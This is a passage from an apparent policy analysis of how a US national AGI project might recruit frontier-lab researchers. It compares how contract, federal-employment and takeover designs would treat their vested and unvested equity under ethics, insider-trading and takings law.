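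William MacAskill considers an international version in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published as work in progress. One possible model is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, with countries voting in proportion to the equity they hold. If governments owned all the shares, staff would need another form of long-term reward.

American politicians have mostly discussed smaller stakes, although Ackerman (2026) called for full public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). He called the idea a "partnership" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI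 reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that Altman's version would give public funds 5% of each leading company.

If a company issued new shares to create that 5% stake, someone with $15 million of its equity would lose about $750,000. They would lose it whether or not they worked for the government, so the stake would not pressure anyone to join a project.

### Staff stay at their company

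Under a government contract, researchers would keep their employer, their shares and their vesting schedule, and the company could go on making refresh grants. Civilian scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had a similar arrangement without shares, in which the University of California employed them and the government paid. Federal pay scales do not cover contractors' staff. On many contracts, the government reimburses only the first several hundred thousand dollars of an employee's annual pay, but the company can pay more from its own funds.

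The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put defence orders first, but it exempts employment contracts. The government could therefore make a company accept the work, but the company would have to find staff willing to do it. A researcher who refused might move to an unclassified team and lose nothing. If the company dismissed the researcher instead, they would normally forfeit their unvested shares and any future grants, as if they had resigned.

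Staff who joined a classified project could find their shares harder to sell. A researcher who knew of a classified breakthrough would have inside information that the company could not publish. Insider-trading law could then bar them from selling for as long as the breakthrough stayed secret and important to investors, unless they had set up a trading plan before learning of it. A colleague who had refused to join and knew nothing of the breakthrough could sell in the next trading window.

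### Staff become federal employees

Tech Force, a federal programme that recruits technologists for two years, gives an idea of what a national project might pay. It advertises salaries of $150,000 to $200,000 (Fortune, 2025) and had taken on about 500 engineers by November 2026 (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). The General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, stops just below $200,000. Congress has let some agencies pay more, including several financial regulators, and could do the same for an AI project. A government department would find it much harder to offer anything like shares.

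A researcher who resigned to take a federal job would forfeit their unvested equity. Scott Kupor, who runs the government's human resources agency, the Office of Personnel Management, wrote in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (2026) that asking recruits to give up deferred pay would be "unworkable". The alternative was to let them take unpaid leave from their companies while their shares continued to vest. But a criminal statute, section 209, bars federal employees from accepting outside pay for their government work.

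The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel removed most of that obstacle in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026). It concluded that restricted stock units may generally keep vesting during leave, because the company granted them for earlier work, not for government service. Kupor notes that the opinion binds the whole executive branch.

The opinion's assumptions would fit a national AI project badly. The Office of Legal Counsel considered a mid-level recruit who would be away for a year and not make policy, and a large listed company with many kinds of customer. It did not consider start-ups. It warned of possible problems if a government contract made up a large part of the company's revenue or the agency's spending, as it might in a national project. It also said that new stock grants during government service could break the law in some circumstances, so a cautious company would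 stop making refresh grants to anyone on leave.

Conflicts of interest are a bigger problem. The U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, usually called section 208, makes it a crime for federal officials to take part personally and substantially in a matter in which they have a financial interest. Under the Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016), the ban applies when the matter would have a "direct and predictable effect" on that interest. Small holdings are exempt, and an example in the Code of Federal Regulations puts the limit for a listed company's stock at $15,000. A researcher with $10 million in the stock of a company that supplied the project would hold more than 600 times the limit.

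Such a researcher would have three ways to comply:

- **Recusal.** The researcher stays out of any matter that affects the company. This is manageable for someone modernising a benefits website, but not for someone whose job is to improve that company's models.
- **A waiver.** According to an archived ethics guide, *18 U.S.C. § 208*, an agency can waive the ban if the interest is not substantial enough to affect the integrity of the employee's work. That would be hard to argue about $10 million. A second kind of waiver covers only certain members of advisory committees.
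- **Sale.** The researcher sells the shares, which ends the conflict as far as those shares are concerned.

A certificate of divestiture makes selling easier by letting an official defer capital gains tax, provided they obtain it before the sale and put the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds. For someone whose $10 million of shares cost them almost nothing, it would defer about $2.4 million of federal tax. At a yield of 4%, that money would earn about $95,000 a year, roughly half a federal salary. But the Code of Federal Regulations excludes gains that count as ordinary income. Shares delivered under restricted stock units have already counted as income at their value on delivery, so only their growth since then qualifies. If the $10 million of shares were worth $8 million on delivery, the certificate would defer only about $480,000 of tax.

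Unvested shares are harder to deal with than vested ones, because the researcher cannot sell them but still gains if the company does well. The company could solve this by vesting the shares early. The Office of Legal Counsel mentions that it once approved accelerated vesting for a federal recruit whose company had made similar arrangements for other former employees. But a company that expected the researcher to return would give up its main financial hold on the researcher.

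Even the present, smaller scheme has drawn ethics objections. In Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026), Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, said that advising on AI while holding AI stock "would have been a no-go" in that White House. But when the administration launched Tech Force, Kupor said that company managers would not have to sell their stock and that officials had worked through the conflict issues, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025). In *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor's potential financial conflicts of interest* (2026), the watchdog group CREW asked for an investigation of Kupor's own interest in one of the programme's partner companies.

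Federal jobs can also end abruptly. In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, was due to run the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), he started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday, partly because he had worked at Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder account, in which the Commerce Department chose someone else, Chris Fall, while Burns was still completing the entry process. Fall had also left by August, according to public reports cited by Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman. A researcher who resigned from a company to take a job like Burns's could have forfeited a large grant for a few days' work at most, which is a strong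 argument for taking leave instead.

### The Army's technology executives

In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201, to serve part-time as senior advisers. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) names them as Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research.

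The Army recruited the executives before it had published much about how it would handle conflicts of interest. An official told Defense One (2025) that there was no answer yet on which projects they would join. MeriTalk reported that on 1 July Democracy Defenders Fund, a political group, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, noting that the executives had kept their industry jobs.

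By June 2026 the unit had seven members, according to The Next Web, and the rules were clearer. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) reports an Army spokesperson saying members must stay out of any matter affecting their financial interests. In January, an Army official had said Sankar could not deal with any AI programme in his reserve role, but had been very helpful on talent management.

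That may be a sensible rule for part-time advisers, but a national AI project could not copy it. The project would want researchers for their knowledge of AI, the subject the Army kept Sankar away from. It would have to make recruits sell their shares, grant them generous waivers or get Congress to change the law. The Army's experience is also a poor guide to how a reluctant researcher would react, because its recruits volunteered and gave up little. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) quotes Serkan Piantino, who joined that year, as saying that people with the right experience "have a duty to offer their service".

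### The government takes over the company

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Courts normally set this at the property's market value on the day of the taking. An employee whose vested shares were taken would therefore receive cash and miss any later rise in the price, much as they would if the company used a repurchase right. An employee who expected the company to build the most valuable technology in history would think the payment far too low.

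The government could also reduce the shares' value without buying them. If it banned private companies from training the most powerful models, AI share prices would probably collapse. American courts seldom order compensation for a regulation that merely makes a business less valuable.

The government might owe employees nothing for unvested shares, because they hold a promise and not yet a share. A 1923 Supreme Court decision suggests this. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steelmaker's output, and the Omnia Commercial Company lost a contract to buy some of that steel cheaply. The court refused Omnia compensation, reasoning that the government had taken the steel but had only frustrated the contract. If the government took an AI company's computers and models and left behind an empty company, it could make the same argument about staff grants.

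The employees would have a better case if the government bought the company's shares and kept the company running, because the company would still owe its staff what it had promised. Private buyers often convert unvested stock units into cash that pays out on the original schedule to people who stay, and the government could do the same. At an unlisted company, staff would also need to know whether a government takeover counted as the sale that double-trigger units require.

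### A researcher with $15 million in equity

A hypothetical researcher at a listed company has $10 million in shares she can sell and $5 million in unvested shares that vest evenly over two years. The government asks her to join a classified project for those two years. She earns $500,000 a year now and would earn $200,000 as a federal employee. The example assumes that the share price stays flat, that she gets no refresh grants, and that she could find another $500,000 job if she lost hers. The table adds two years of salary to her equity, in millions of dollars, before tax and spending.

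| Design | What happens to the unvested shares | If she joins | If she refuses | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company contract | They vest either way, because refusers get other work | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 |
| Company contract | Refusers are dismissed and lose them | 16.0 | 11.0 | 5.0 |
| Federal job | They vest while she is on leave | 15.4 | 16.0 | −0.6 |
| Federal job | She resigns and loses them | 10.4 | 16.0 | −5.6 |
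| Takeover | The government pays only those who join | 15.4 | 11.0 | 4.4 |
| Takeover | The government pays everyone | 15.4 | 16.0 | −0.6 |
| Takeover | The government cancels them for everyone | 10.4 | 11.0 | −0.6 |

A negative figure means she would be better off refusing. If she has to resign to take the federal job, the unvested shares give her a reason to refuse, because she can keep them by staying. If they vest while she is on leave, they don't affect her choice, and joining costs her only the $600,000 in lost salary.

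One claim about a national project is that nobody this wealthy could be made to join by their need for a salary. That is true of this researcher. If she sold all her vested shares and paid 37% in tax, she would have $6.3 million, which would yield about $250,000 a year at 4%, more than the federal salary.

But wealth also makes it easier for her to accept the job if she wants it. Taking leave for the project would cost her $600,000, less than 4% of what she would otherwise have. A colleague with no savings and a large mortgage might agree with the project's aims but be unable to take the pay cut. The claim also applies to fewer people than headlines about AI fortunes suggest, since Anthropic's staff were still waiting to sell most of their shares in early December 2026. Under a company contract, the project could also match industry pay.

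The three takeover cases show that the state could use unvested shares to hold staff only if it paid those who joined the project and not those who refused. If it paid everyone for their unvested shares, or cancelled everyone's, a researcher would have no financial reason to join. This contradicts a second claim, that the state could hold staff just by keeping their grants alive or letting them lapse. If only those who joined were paid, a researcher would refuse only if she valued her freedom at least as much as a 40% increase in wealth, on the logarithmic measure used earlier.

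The same terms would put much more pressure on a newer colleague with $5 million unvested but only $500,000 in shares to sell. That person would have $5.9 million after joining and $1.5 million after refusing, almost a fourfold difference. A government that relied on unvested grants would therefore have more leverage over recent recruits than over the long-serving researchers it probably wanted most.

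The hold would also wear off. The researcher would have only $2.5 million left to vest after a year and nothing after two. A company under contract could renew the hold with refresh grants, but a government that had bought all the shares would need to offer cash bonuses, which the law also limits for federal employees.

Rival labs are the main protection for someone who refuses, because they can replace a lost equity grant. If the leading labs merged into one national project, as Aschenbrenner expects, the country might have no rival lab left. The researcher might then have to take a university job at $150,000 a year. Refusing would cost her $5.1 million if the government paid only those who joined, but $100,000 if it paid everyone.
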